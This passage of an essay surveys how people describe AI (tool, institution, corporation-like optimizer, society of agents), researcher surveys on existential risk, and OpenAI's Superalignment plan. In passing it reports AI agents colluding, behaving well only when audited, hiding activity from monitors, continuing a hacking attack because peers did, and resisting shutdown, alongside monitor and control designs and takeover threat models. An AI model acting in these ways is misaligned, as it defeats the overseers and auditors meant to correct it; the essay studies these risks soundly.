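Those people may not stay in the process. In *Automating AI Research*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) writes that he has reluctantly come to expect AI research to be automated from end to end. Anthropic says full self-improvement might increase the risk of humans losing control. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025) would prefer developers to aim for AI that does research with people, and Narayanan also hopes for "co-superintelligence".

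In a September 2026 note, Narayanan says that people can keep control without approving every task, as long as the overall process still depends on them at enough points. He warns that full self-improvement could end that dependence, and he considers it a better target for regulation than the amount of computing power a company uses. In 2025, he and Kapoor thought regulators were mostly right to focus on how people use AI rather than on how companies develop it. He still describes AI as normal technology, "unless and until" something like self-improvement changes that. He has kept the description but added a goal for a future in which it might stop being true, which suggests that the forecast matters more to him than the term "normal technology".

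*AI is not normal technology* rejects the label but says Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be correct, precisely because AI is not normal and defenders must not fall behind. The label may have more influence on people who haven't read the argument. A legal scholar reviewing the work for Jotwell praises the label as a catchphrase and expects it to cause "constructive misinterpretation". Narayanan complained in July that people hear "normal" and assume they know what he means, when he isn't talking about something like a hammer or a toothbrush.

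### The managers who always follow the AI

Suppose a company's managers ask an AI about every large decision, such as which factory to close or which rival to buy, and always follow its recommendation. The AI only answers questions. The managers can ignore it or cancel the subscription, and they are legally responsible for what the company does. The AI is a tool by any ordinary definition, but the managers rely on its judgement instead of their own.

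The managers may have had sensible reasons for coming to defer to the AI. Suppose their company makes 40 large decisions a year, each between two options. The AI would get 36 right, and the managers alone would get 28. They disagree on 14 decisions, and the AI is right about 11 of those. If the managers overruled it every time, the company would make eight fewer good decisions a year, so a board that looked at the record would tell them to stop overruling it. But once the managers stop forming their own views, they lose the chance to catch the three decisions the AI gets wrong and they would have got right, and they may not notice if a new version of the AI is worse.

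Narayanan describes something similar, a "dependence spiral" in which people use AI for work they haven't mastered, lose what skill they had, and then need the AI more. He advises them to master a task before using AI for it. That is good advice for a professor, but a company whose managers spend months learning to work without AI could fall behind one whose managers don't. Branwen expected competition to turn tools into agents, but even if a tool never becomes an agent, competition could leave managers just approving what it recommends.

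In large decisions, it is hard for the managers to set the company's aims and leave the AI to work out only how to achieve them, though they might say that this is what they do. Whether to recommend closing a factory, for example, depends on how much the jobs there matter compared with the savings. If the managers haven't decided that themselves, the AI's recommendation will depend on a weighting they didn't choose.

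Legal responsibility is a weaker safeguard than it seems. A manager who might have to explain a disaster in court has a reason to check the AI's advice, but also a reason to follow it, because "we did what the best system recommended" sounds like a good defence. Calling the AI a tool could also encourage deference, since people who wonder what a human consultant stands to gain from a recommendation may not ask the same about software. Wiener's gadget worshippers trusted machines because they seemed objective, and an AI seems more objective when it is described as a calculator than when it is described as a god.

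In the July talk, Narayanan said that a future in which AI owns and runs companies, and hires and fires people, would already be a catastrophe for human dignity and democracy, whether or not the AI was aligned. His objection applies however well the AI manages. But employees of such a company might notice little difference between an AI that runs it and managers who always obey one. The main difference is that the managers can stop obeying, though they become less able to as they forget how to manage without the AI's help.

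Alignment also matters more in this company than Narayanan and Kapoor's account suggests. If the AI's advice slightly favoured its developer's business partners, no email filter or secure browser would catch it, and the managers would approve every biased decision. They need an AI with good judgement and honest intentions nearly as much as someone who openly hands power to a machine does. A board could check how much control it still has by asking how often the managers rejected the AI's advice last year and what happened when they did.

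## AI described as an institution

A board that checks how often managers overrule an AI is relying on people with separate jobs to catch one another's mistakes, as courts and governments do. Some writers think this is the best way to approach AI in general. When they describe AI as an institution, they are making at least one of these claims:

1. Large AI models resemble libraries, markets and bureaucracies, because they organize knowledge that many people produced.
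2. Corporations and markets already behave like superintelligences, so people have experience of living with them.
3. Advanced AI will be a society of many agents, which will need institutions of its own.

A person can accept one of these claims and reject the others. The sociologist James Evans co-wrote a paper denying that today's large models are agents and a later one predicting a society of hundreds of billions of AI agents. The papers don't quite contradict each other, since the earlier one allows that future systems may be different, but they raise different concerns.

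### Libraries, markets and bureaucracies

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) compares AI models with two kinds of invention. Writing, print and libraries let people use what others have learned. Markets, bureaucracies and elections compress what millions of people know and want into something simple enough to act on. The price of wheat, for instance, reflects weather and transport costs in many countries, but a baker needs to know only the price. A language model does some of both. It learns which words tend to follow which in an enormous body of human writing, then uses those patterns to produce new text. Someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter draws on the work of thousands of earlier applicants.

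Compressing information always loses some of it, and the loss can favour one group over another. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as social technology* (2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi give the example of nineteenth-century Chicago, where traders sorted grain into broad grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect it. The grain elevator owners who bought from farmers could mix good grain with worse until the blend barely qualified for a higher grade. Farmers felt cheated but struggled to explain how. Farrell and Shalizi expect people disadvantaged by AI to have similar trouble, because even engineers often can't say what a model's internal categories mean.

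On this view, giving a model good aims matters less than building institutions to limit the damage it does. People did this for earlier technologies, with libel law and peer review for print, and deposit insurance and securities regulators for markets. Farrell and colleagues stress that these institutions took sustained effort to create and needed constant revision.

Farrell and Shalizi also argue that officials often have to choose between goals that have no common measure. During the Second World War, the American War Production Board had to weigh military needs against civilian ones. A machine could predict the effects of each plan, but no calculation can determine how much civilian hardship a tank justifies. A superintelligence might find a plan that was better for both soldiers and civilians, but once no such plans remained, somebody would still have to choose. This is a reason to want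 institutions however capable AI becomes.

The claim that AI models aren't agents depends more on a forecast. In March 2025, Farrell and colleagues wrote that all existing systems were very far from the human ability to explore the world, revise beliefs and set new goals. AI agents now finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day. A model can also be both a product of human culture and an agent, as a civil servant is. If so, people need to care about its aims as well as the institutions around it.

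Farrell and Shalizi think expecting a godlike AI has already harmed real institutions. One of them asked someone close to DOGE, Elon Musk's project to cut the American government, whether firing so many experts would endanger national security. The person replied that it wouldn't matter, because artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive in 2026 and most of the jobs would have to go anyway. Farrell and Shalizi accept that the cuts had many causes. The person may have believed the forecast, or may have already wanted the cuts and used it as an excuse.

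### Corporations as superintelligences

Kuipers (2012) thought the risk of robots taking over was very small, but argued that people already share the world with artificial agents in the form of corporations. He wanted to define the rights and responsibilities of both people and corporations so that they could live together. The novelist Charlie Stross called corporations "slow AIs" in a 2017 talk. According to Boing Boing (2017), Stross thinks technology billionaires who fear runaway AI are projecting onto computers their fears of the businesses they nominally run. Even if this is true of some billionaires, their motives are poor evidence about whether AI is dangerous.

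The comparison has some merit. A corporation can pursue profit in ways none of its employees would choose alone, and it can do things no individual can, such as build an airliner. Scott Alexander, in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), agrees that a superintelligence, like a corporation, would be a non-human optimizer, but warns against taking the comparison too far.

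Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* explains that corporations, unlike a superintelligence, are superhuman only at work they can divide among many people. On other tasks they are about as good as a capable person, and sometimes worse. A company could hire a thousand average chess players and still lose to a champion. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* adds that Bostrom reserved the term "collective superintelligence" for systems far more powerful than any existing human group.

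Corporations also run at human speed, and their employees can refuse orders, go on strike or talk to journalists. Much of what keeps corporations under control might therefore disappear if AI did all their work.

People who accept the comparison between AI and corporations disagree on what to do about AI. In the video transcript *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation*, Robert Miles says they tend to divide along political lines. Some conclude that corporations are a threat like misaligned AI and need much tighter control, while others find it reassuring that people have coped with corporations so far. They draw opposite goals from the same description, probably because they already held different opinions of corporations.

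### A society of agents

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) reject the idea of one machine improving itself until it has godlike intelligence. They think intelligence has always grown by becoming more social. Language let each generation build on the last, and writing and bureaucracy let organizations hold knowledge that no single member had. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts didn't understand how the accounts affected the whole economy, but the accounting system worked anyway. They expect the next step to involve eight billion people and, eventually, trillions of AI agents.

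Evans and his co-authors draw part of their evidence from individual models. When the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B work on a hard problem, they produce something like a debate between different perspectives, with questions and corrections. Evans and his co-authors report that encouraging this debate made the models more accurate. This supports the idea that argument helps reasoning, but it is weak evidence that AI will remain divided among many independent agents, because a model that debates internally is still one agent.

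In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) give an economic reason to expect many agents. The most capable model is too expensive for most jobs, so businesses will use cheaper, specialised agents that pass work to one another. To write a financial report, one agent might plan the work, a second find company filings, a third extract the figures and a fourth analyse them. A large enough network could do everything people routinely do before any single agent could. Tomašev and colleagues call this "patchwork AGI" and warn that it might arrive without anyone noticing.

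Developers now run large teams of agents, but many of these are copies of one general model, so a network of many agents may not contain many different minds.

If AI does become a society, alignment has to achieve something different. Evans and his co-authors compare reinforcement learning from human feedback to a parent correcting a child, and doubt that it could work for billions of agents. They propose "institutional alignment", in which AI agents and people hold defined roles and check one another. A courtroom works because everyone knows what a judge, an attorney and a jury are supposed to do, whoever fills those roles. Similarly, a labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring software for discrimination, and a court's AI might check whether the department had exceeded its powers.

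Tomašev and colleagues describe the machinery in more detail. They would put agents in a controlled market with four layers of defence:

- Market rules would tie each agent to a legal owner, make it deposit money that it loses if it misbehaves, and halt trading when activity looks dangerous.
- Safety standards would apply to each agent before it could enter the market.
- Monitors, both human and automated, would look for collusion and for sudden jumps in what groups of agents can do.
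- Laws and insurance would determine who pays when something goes wrong.

They think a system like this may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because regulators can observe transactions between agents more easily than an AGI's internal thoughts. But they also say that every agent must be individually aligned, so they see institutions as a supplement to aligning models.

### An AI-run loan office

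Suppose a bank lets AI agents run a loan office. One agent collects documents, another estimates whether the applicant will repay, and a third approves or rejects the loan. A fourth audits the decisions.

| Possible problem | What testers must verify in the models | What people must build around them |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | Accuracy, including on unusual applications | Appeals to a person who can reverse a decision |
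| Discrimination | The reasons a model gives are its real reasons | Outside audits that compare results between groups |
| Agents exceeding their roles | They respect limits and stop when told | Accounts that the agents have no means of opening |
| Collusion | They report other agents' misconduct | An auditor from another developer, and records that no agent can alter |
| Harm to applicants | They don't deceive applicants about the terms | A bank that is legally liable and insured |

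Good institutions can find errors that an average hides. Suppose the bank wrongly rejects 200 of 10,000 applicants a month, or 2%. Those 200 include 40 of the 100 applicants with seasonal jobs, such as fishing, whose income the model rates as unreliable. If auditors check 500 applications at random, they will see about five from seasonal workers, including about two wrongful rejections, which they could easily dismiss as bad luck. If they check all 100 seasonal workers, they will find a 40% error rate. But somebody has to think of checking seasonal workers, and the bank may first hear about them through an appeals process.

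Giving the model better values wouldn't settle every question, either. The bank can lend to more poor applicants if it accepts more defaults, which may mean charging everyone higher interest. Reasonable people disagree about how many more it should lend to, so its owners, the regulator and elected politicians need some way to decide.

Institutions can't fully make up for a bad model, though. If the agents behave well only when they recognize an audit, the auditors' figures will be wrong. A human reviewer who has 30 seconds for each case will probably approve whatever the AI recommends. Because people can reverse a bad loan, the bank needs less from each model than someone building a sovereign would, but it still needs each model to be honest and obey its limits.

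### Großmann's case against solving alignment

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) argues that trying to align AI with human values is "misguided".

He first argues that alignment has no clear target. People's values conflict and change, and AI may change them too, for instance by making people more comfortable with machines that act independently. Judging an AI by its results doesn't help, because results depend on things nobody could have known. If an AI had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000, its users might have been delighted. If transformers later caused a disaster, people could call the invention misaligned, but only in hindsight.

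He adds that nobody could guarantee that an AI would always meet even a clear target. Computer scientists have proved that no general method can check every sufficiently complex program for such properties. Developers can monitor an AI instead, but it may hide what it is doing. They can also train it to behave well, but training rewards approximate measures of good behaviour. A very low failure rate may still produce many failures if people use the system millions of times.

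Finally, he argues that aligned systems could cause harm together. He cites Shen and colleagues, who built organizations of agents from models trained to follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written principles for its AI. The organizations achieved business goals better than single agents did, but followed the ethical principles less well. Großmann also quotes an agent involved in a hacking incident at OpenAI. The agent recognized that its users had not intended the attack, but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue".

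These arguments make it unlikely that anyone will solve alignment once and for all, but they don't make the attempt misguided. The mathematical results concern methods that would have to work for every system in every situation. Großmann acknowledges that engineers can sometimes verify a particular system, and they can design systems to be easier to check. Rare failures are also a reason to do more alignment work. If people use an AI 100 million times, cutting its failure rate from one in a thousand to one in a million reduces failures from 100,000 to 100.

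The evidence about groups of agents is in some tension with Großmann's complaint about targets. Shen and colleagues needed a usable standard of good behaviour to conclude that organizations behaved worse. Großmann accepts that studies like theirs use different definitions of alignment and don't establish that the agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. The results suggest that agents that behave well on their own won't necessarily do so in a group, but not that groups of badly behaved agents would do just as well.

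Großmann's own conclusions are milder than "misguided". He calls alignment "an important form of risk control" and wants it to complement political and social measures. He objects to those who treat it as a complete solution, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt AI development until someone solves the alignment problem. If no final solution exists, supporters of a halt need to say how much safety would be enough for development to resume.

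They can also reasonably reply that Großmann wants society to keep monitoring AI, repairing damage and adapting, which is possible only if society survives each failure. If people get only one attempt at aligning a superintelligence, his doubts about guarantees are a good argument for not building one.

### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, raise a more basic problem with relying on institutions. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because economies and governments can't work without people. Companies need workers, who then have wages to spend. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so they have reasons to educate people and keep them reasonably content. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less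 responsive to them.

Even without rebelling, AI could remove the dependence of companies and governments on people. Companies that replaced workers with AI would outcompete those that didn't, and governments would come to rely on taxes from AI profits. An army of machines wouldn't refuse to fire on protesters. People might keep their votes but lose their influence over governments, and eventually they might be unable to afford land or energy.

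The loan office could contribute to this if companies run by AI became safer borrowers than people, because the bank would then lend more to them and less to people who wanted to buy a house. The office could still pass every audit, since each agent would follow its instructions and each decision would be correct by the bank's rules.

One institution may not be able to correct another, either. If AI took most jobs, a government could tax its profits and pay everyone an income. But citizens would depend on the government for money, and the government would no longer need their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how many major corporate decisions AI makes, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, and giving people AI delegates to represent them. They admit nobody has a convincing plan for preventing the whole process.

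*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the Alignment Forum, offers several replies. People would still own capital after they stopped earning wages, and AI could invest it for them. Political leaders and the heads of AI companies would have truthful AI advisers to warn them if they were losing control, and these leaders are few enough to cooperate. Handing decisions to a well-aligned AI might also be good for people, because human leaders are often selfish and incompetent. According to the notes, if alignment works, power is much more likely to end up with a few people than with no humans at all.

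That would be little comfort to everyone else. The reply also depends on the advisers being honest, which makes aligning individual models more important. The notes suggest that people can deal with the problem as it develops, since it would be gradual. They may be able to, but Kulveit and colleagues expect strikes, taxes and protests to weaken, and these are among the main ways people have forced institutions to change.

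Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include the pressures that worsen disempowerment but leave out the people who would fight it. He thinks the expectation of powerful AI could cause a social upheaval before the AI exists. Beliefs about AI could change what happens even if they are wrong, just as a sound bank can fail if enough customers expect it to and withdraw their money. This is a good reason not to treat the decline as inevitable, though people who resist can lose, and a frightened public might support a government that used AI to suppress dissent.

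### Rules for agents that are abler than their rule-makers

People can sometimes govern those who are better at a task than they are. A tennis umpire doesn't need to play as well as the players, because the umpire only has to see where the ball lands. Regulating very capable agents would probably be more like inspecting taxes, where the inspector has to understand schemes that clever accountants designed to escape notice.

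Tomašev and colleagues would keep some of the monitors' tests secret because they expect agents to learn where the limits are and stay just inside them. They also worry that agents could overwhelm human reviewers with more decisions than they could check, or take control of the system that enforces the rules. Evans and colleagues would use AI to regulate AI, since they doubt that business school graduates with spreadsheets can catch trading firms whose AI systems collude. This could work if the regulators' AI were about as capable as the traders' and reliably acted in the public's interest. Engineers would again have to verify that the model met these conditions.

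Separate roles also provide little protection if the agents filling them act as one. Tomašev and colleagues note that copies of a single model may cooperate unusually well, which is useful when they write a report together but a problem when one is supposed to audit another. A courtroom wouldn't be fair if the same person were judge, attorney and jury, however clearly the law defined each role. Agents might not even need to communicate to coordinate, since pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices high just by observing the market.

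The obvious remedies for collusion are to use models from different developers, look for suspicious patterns in their transactions and limit how much power any group can acquire. Different models may still share weaknesses, because developers use similar data and methods. Collusion isn't inevitable, however. In one experiment that Großmann describes, agents that privately discussed colluding didn't always go through with it.

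The bank could test its auditor by planting fraudulent loans and counting how many the auditor reports. It could run the test once with an auditor built on the same model as the lending agents and once with an auditor from another company. If both caught nearly all the planted loans, the bank would have some reason to trust the arrangement, provided the agents couldn't tell which loans were planted.

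## What AI researchers believe AI is, and what they want from safety work

AI researchers test whether an AI is honest or stays within its limits, but they disagree about what kind of thing they are testing. Some expect advanced AI to remain software that people can switch off, while others expect it to develop its own aims and resist being switched off. Surveys can show whether researchers who disagree about what AI is also want different things from safety work.

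### Controllable tool or uncontrollable agent

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people who work on AI and received 111 replies. Most of those emailed had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Field defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that does better scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, then asked people how far they agreed with nine statements. The statements came from objections researchers had raised in 42 earlier interviews about AI risk.

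| Average agreement (1 = strongly disagree, 5 = strongly agree) | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs may have welfare that people should care about | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
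| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field found two clusters of beliefs. People who expected AI to be a tool without goals also tended to think that its risks are overstated and that people can always switch it off. Field calls this the "AI as controllable tool" view. People with the "AI as uncontrollable agent" view believe that self-preservation drives will emerge by themselves and that technical researchers should worry about catastrophe.

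These beliefs correlated with how much caution people wanted. Those who wanted AGI soon averaged 3.4 on the statement about turning AIs off, while those who never wanted it averaged 1.8. This was the closest Field came to asking about the goals of alignment. Field didn't ask whether a partly aligned AI would be worth having, or whether people would prefer an AI that obeys or one that has good values. Field also didn't ask about godlike AI, and an agent can have its own aims and be hard to control without being godlike.

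Safety researchers and academics disagreed most about how dangerous AI is and whether people can turn it off. They differed by only about half a point on whether AI will be a tool, and by even less on whether it will try to preserve itself. Their disagreement therefore seems to be more about whether AI is controllable than about whether it is a tool or an agent.

*The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, reports a similar split in experts' public statements. Some expect whoever builds superintelligence first to dominate the world with it, while others expect humanity to lose control of it and probably die out. Both groups think superintelligence could outmanoeuvre any human attempt to control it if its goals were wrong, but the first group is more confident that developers will solve that problem in time. The groups can therefore agree that superintelligence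 would be immensely powerful but disagree about whether to race to build it.

People in industry were the most inclined to call catastrophic risks overstated, but they also disagreed most strongly with the claim that safety work wastes time. They may have had other kinds of safety work in mind, such as making products reliable.

The figures for safety researchers are unreliable. Field puts them at 9% of the sample, or about ten people, but all the safety researchers' averages are multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven people rated the statements. If so, an average of 1.29 could mean that five people strongly disagreed and two disagreed. Most of the safety researchers had taken part in the same Cambridge fellowship, so they may have influenced one another's views.

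### What a short reading changed

Field also ran a small experiment, which comes closer than the correlations to testing whether a description changes researchers' views. Each person read one of four randomly assigned texts and then rated the nine statements again. Three of the texts were Stuart Russell's summary of the alignment problem; Bill Joy's essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", which warns about several technologies; and an excerpt from Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness" that described a dramatic near future. The fourth, used for comparison, was a *Wired* article about blocking malicious uses of AI that mentioned neither AGI nor human extinction.

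People became slightly more concerned after reading, but Field found no statistically significant effect. Readers found Russell's text the most convincing. One reader dismissed their text as "the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

The result fits the idea that a few paragraphs seldom change the minds of people who already have firm views. But only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 for each text, and such a small experiment could easily miss a modest effect. Thibodeau and Boroditsky's later crime experiment needed 521 people to detect one. Field's four texts also made different arguments about different subjects, so even a large effect would not have shown that the description caused it.

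Field suspects that many sceptics don't know the research. Among people who knew about scalable oversight, meaning ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals will seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. Knowing this term had a weaker link to people's views. Its correlation with rejecting the claim that risks are overstated was 0.23, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers.

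In Field's detailed results, 21% of respondents knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, about 16% knew a little about it, and the remaining 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it. The abstract instead gives 21% as the share who had heard of it at all. Concern about AI could also lead to familiarity with such concepts, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it.

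### What worries researchers most

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey run from University College London (UCL) in the summer of 2024. The team invited 99,516 people who had written AI papers and analysed 4,260 responses. One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 people answered it in their own words. The team sorted these answers by hand, placing each in up to three categories.

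Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3.4% of researchers named existential risk. Malicious use came first at 10.6%, followed by other misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Another 4.0% worried about alignment and control. Karanam, who sorted most of the answers, warns that the figure for existential risk is incomplete on its own. Adding the people who named advanced AI or human disempowerment brings the total to about one in ten at most.

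About as many researchers (3.0%) worried that people would trust AI blindly. One feared "blind use of AI, without understanding of its limitations", especially in deciding social policy. Critics of describing AI as godlike also fear blind trust, but this researcher worried that people would overrate flawed software.

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers see AI as "normal technology", in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense. The answers about misuse fit that description because the danger they describe comes from people. But 51% of respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable, and 24% disagreed. A researcher can fear misuse most and still expect superintelligence, since a criminal with a superintelligent assistant would be frightening.

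Researchers who thought AGI was inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% versus 1%). They were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Expecting powerful AI evidently doesn't lead everyone to want more caution. Some may want its benefits sooner, and others may see little point in delaying something they consider inevitable.

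### Asking for a probability of extinction

In autumn 2023, the research group AI Impacts had asked about extinction directly. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading venues. Each person gave a probability in response to one of three questions, assigned at random:

- The chance that future AI advances will cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5%.
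- The chance that human inability to control advanced AI will cause the same outcome. The median was 10%.
- The chance that AI advances will cause it within 100 years. The median was 5%.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), read the survey questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required respondents to assume that someone will eventually build a machine that outperforms humans at every task, which not every researcher accepts. He thought almost any answer to such questions could support an alarming conclusion. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher, took part but regretted it because the questions didn't specify how AI would cause extinction.

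Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied that people should know whether most AI researchers consider extinction a real concern. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives her fuller defence. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey, so few people can have quit in protest. Respondents who had thought little about smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. She concedes that nobody can tell how much of the 5% refers to extinction rather than permanent disempowerment.

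The survey's results partly answer Dietterich's complaint about the assumption that someone will build such a machine. The three extinction questions didn't ask respondents to assume this. A separate question did, and its median for "extremely bad" outcomes was also 5%, so the assumption doesn't seem to have inflated the figure. But all four questions prompted respondents to think about extinction, so comparing them can't show what researchers would have said unprompted.

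O'Donovan's UCL survey shows what AI researchers say unprompted, whereas Grace's asks them for probabilities. Someone who thinks AI will certainly spread misinformation and has a 5% chance of causing extinction could sincerely name misinformation in the UCL survey and write 5% in Grace's. Most people invited to either survey did not respond. Grace's had a response rate of 15%. The UCL team reports 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey, but the responses they analysed came from about 4% of the people they invited.

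The wording of the question affected the researchers' forecasts. Extinction through loss of control is one way that AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general. Yet researchers whose question mentioned loss of control gave a higher median and a higher mean (19.4% against 16.2%). Mentioning loss of control may have made disaster easier to imagine, or some researchers may have estimated the risk assuming control had already failed.

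The wording of questions about progress seems to have mattered far more. On average, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When Grace and colleagues asked other participants about every occupation instead, the date for a 50% chance was 2116. The two sets of questions differed in other ways too, but a 69-year gap between such similar achievements suggests that many researchers don't have a settled forecast that a description of AI could change or leave unchanged.

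### What researchers want from safety work

Grace and colleagues also asked researchers about Russell's version of the alignment problem, in which an advanced AI gives people exactly what they ask for instead of what they want. More than half called it very important or among the most important problems in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI, but they didn't generally think it was more valuable to work on at the time. Separately, 70% wanted society to give AI safety research higher priority. Grace and colleagues defined that research broadly enough to include making models easier to understand, so the answer doesn't show whether researchers wanted perfect alignment or fewer accidents.

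A smaller survey of 475 AAAI members, which O'Donovan and colleagues summarize, is more informative about goals. Asked to choose, 77% put designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing AGI directly. An acceptable balance sounds like a goal that can be met to different degrees. But 76% also thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI, so most of them probably weren't thinking about a machine that people would have only one chance to align.

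Researchers' expectations may have changed since these surveys. In 2023, researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could solve long-standing mathematical problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years. Three years later, Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, and MoveTheNeedle.news reported that the proof had passed independent checks. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In 2023, about 35% had said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38% had said faster. The questions and samples may differ too much to show a trend.

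In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks over three rounds, with a chance to read one another's reasons and revise their answers. Two of the risks were people using AI as a weapon and AI having dangerous capabilities, such as deception and copying itself, that could cause harm with or without a malicious user. The experts put both among the five most severe risks, so people can worry about AI both as a tool and as an agent.

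The experts gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if no new safeguards were added. With practical safeguards, they expected less severe harm but still put the chance above 10%. They evidently thought partial measures were useful, which fits a graded goal. But "catastrophe" here could mean a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion, and people could recover from either. In a survey for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Expecting disasters on that scale doesn't imply that alignment must succeed the first time.

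### Why picture and goal might go together

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports 25 researchers' views on what would happen if AI automated AI research. Many expected AI to develop gradually from a "tool" or "assistant" into an "autonomous AI developer". They saw tool and agent as successive stages, so Field's earlier survey may have divided some people according to which stage they had in mind.

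The interviews also show why a link between how researchers picture AI and what they want from safety work is consistent with three explanations: the picture shapes the goal, a forecast shapes both, or the picture serves a goal people already have. Researchers at leading AI companies said their leaders encouraged them to discuss self-improving AI. In universities, one participant said, raising the subject could get someone "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A student who hears colleagues treat AI as ordinary software may never ask whether it could resist correction, so the picture could influence what the student wants from safety work.

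Researchers' forecasts could explain the same pattern. Company researchers said they had watched AI overcome one supposed limit after another. In Field's survey, safety researchers were much more likely than academics to think that existing methods could produce AGI, and less likely to think AGI was too distant to worry about. People who expect this have reason both to doubt that AI will remain a tool and to want more caution.

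Financial motives may also affect what researchers say about AI. Sceptics told Field and colleagues that AI companies exaggerate what their systems can do because they need investors, while a company researcher said that academics feared losing funding if they talked about AGI. People who strongly believe in AGI also tend to join the companies, so company and university researchers could hold different views before their colleagues or employers influence them.

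Comparing researchers who share a forecast but describe AI differently would help to separate these explanations, but Field's sample is too small. Only 27% agreed that existing methods can produce AGI, at most about 30 people, and splitting them by whether they call AI a tool would leave very few in each group. Surveying the same researchers again after AI's recent progress in mathematics could be more informative. If those who now expect AGI sooner also want more caution, but still describe AI as a tool, their new forecast would explain the added caution better than their description of AI would.

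## What developers have built or proposed on the strength of each description

AI companies' plans are a better test than surveys of whether people who describe AI differently also build it differently. Companies have to turn their views into training methods and products, while a researcher may never act on survey answers. A company may still not follow through on its plan, as happened with OpenAI's, the most ambitious of them.

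### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team to work out within four years how to align superintelligence. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), they wrote that superintelligence would have "vast power", could arrive that decade and might lead to human extinction. They admitted that nobody knew how to stop such a system from going rogue.

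They wanted AI systems much smarter than people to follow human intent. This was a more modest goal than the description might suggest, because it did not require the systems to work out what is good. But reinforcement learning from human feedback would stop working once models were too clever for people to judge their answers reliably.

The team planned to build an AI that could do alignment research about as well as a person, run it on a vast amount of computing power, and use it to align more capable systems step by step. Before trusting this automated researcher, they would:

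- use other AI systems to help people judge work that was too hard for them to judge alone, and study how well the training carried over to tasks that nobody could supervise;
- search automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the model;
- train some models to be misaligned on purpose, and check that their methods caught the worst cases.

The method was gradual, although a promise to "solve" alignment by a deadline sounds all-or-nothing. Leike said that year that he didn't know how to align a system vastly smarter than humans, and that perhaps nobody alive could. He thought people only needed to align the next generation of models, which is a much easier problem. In the announcement, the team also allowed for falling short, hoping its findings would help others plan if it couldn't become confident in a solution.

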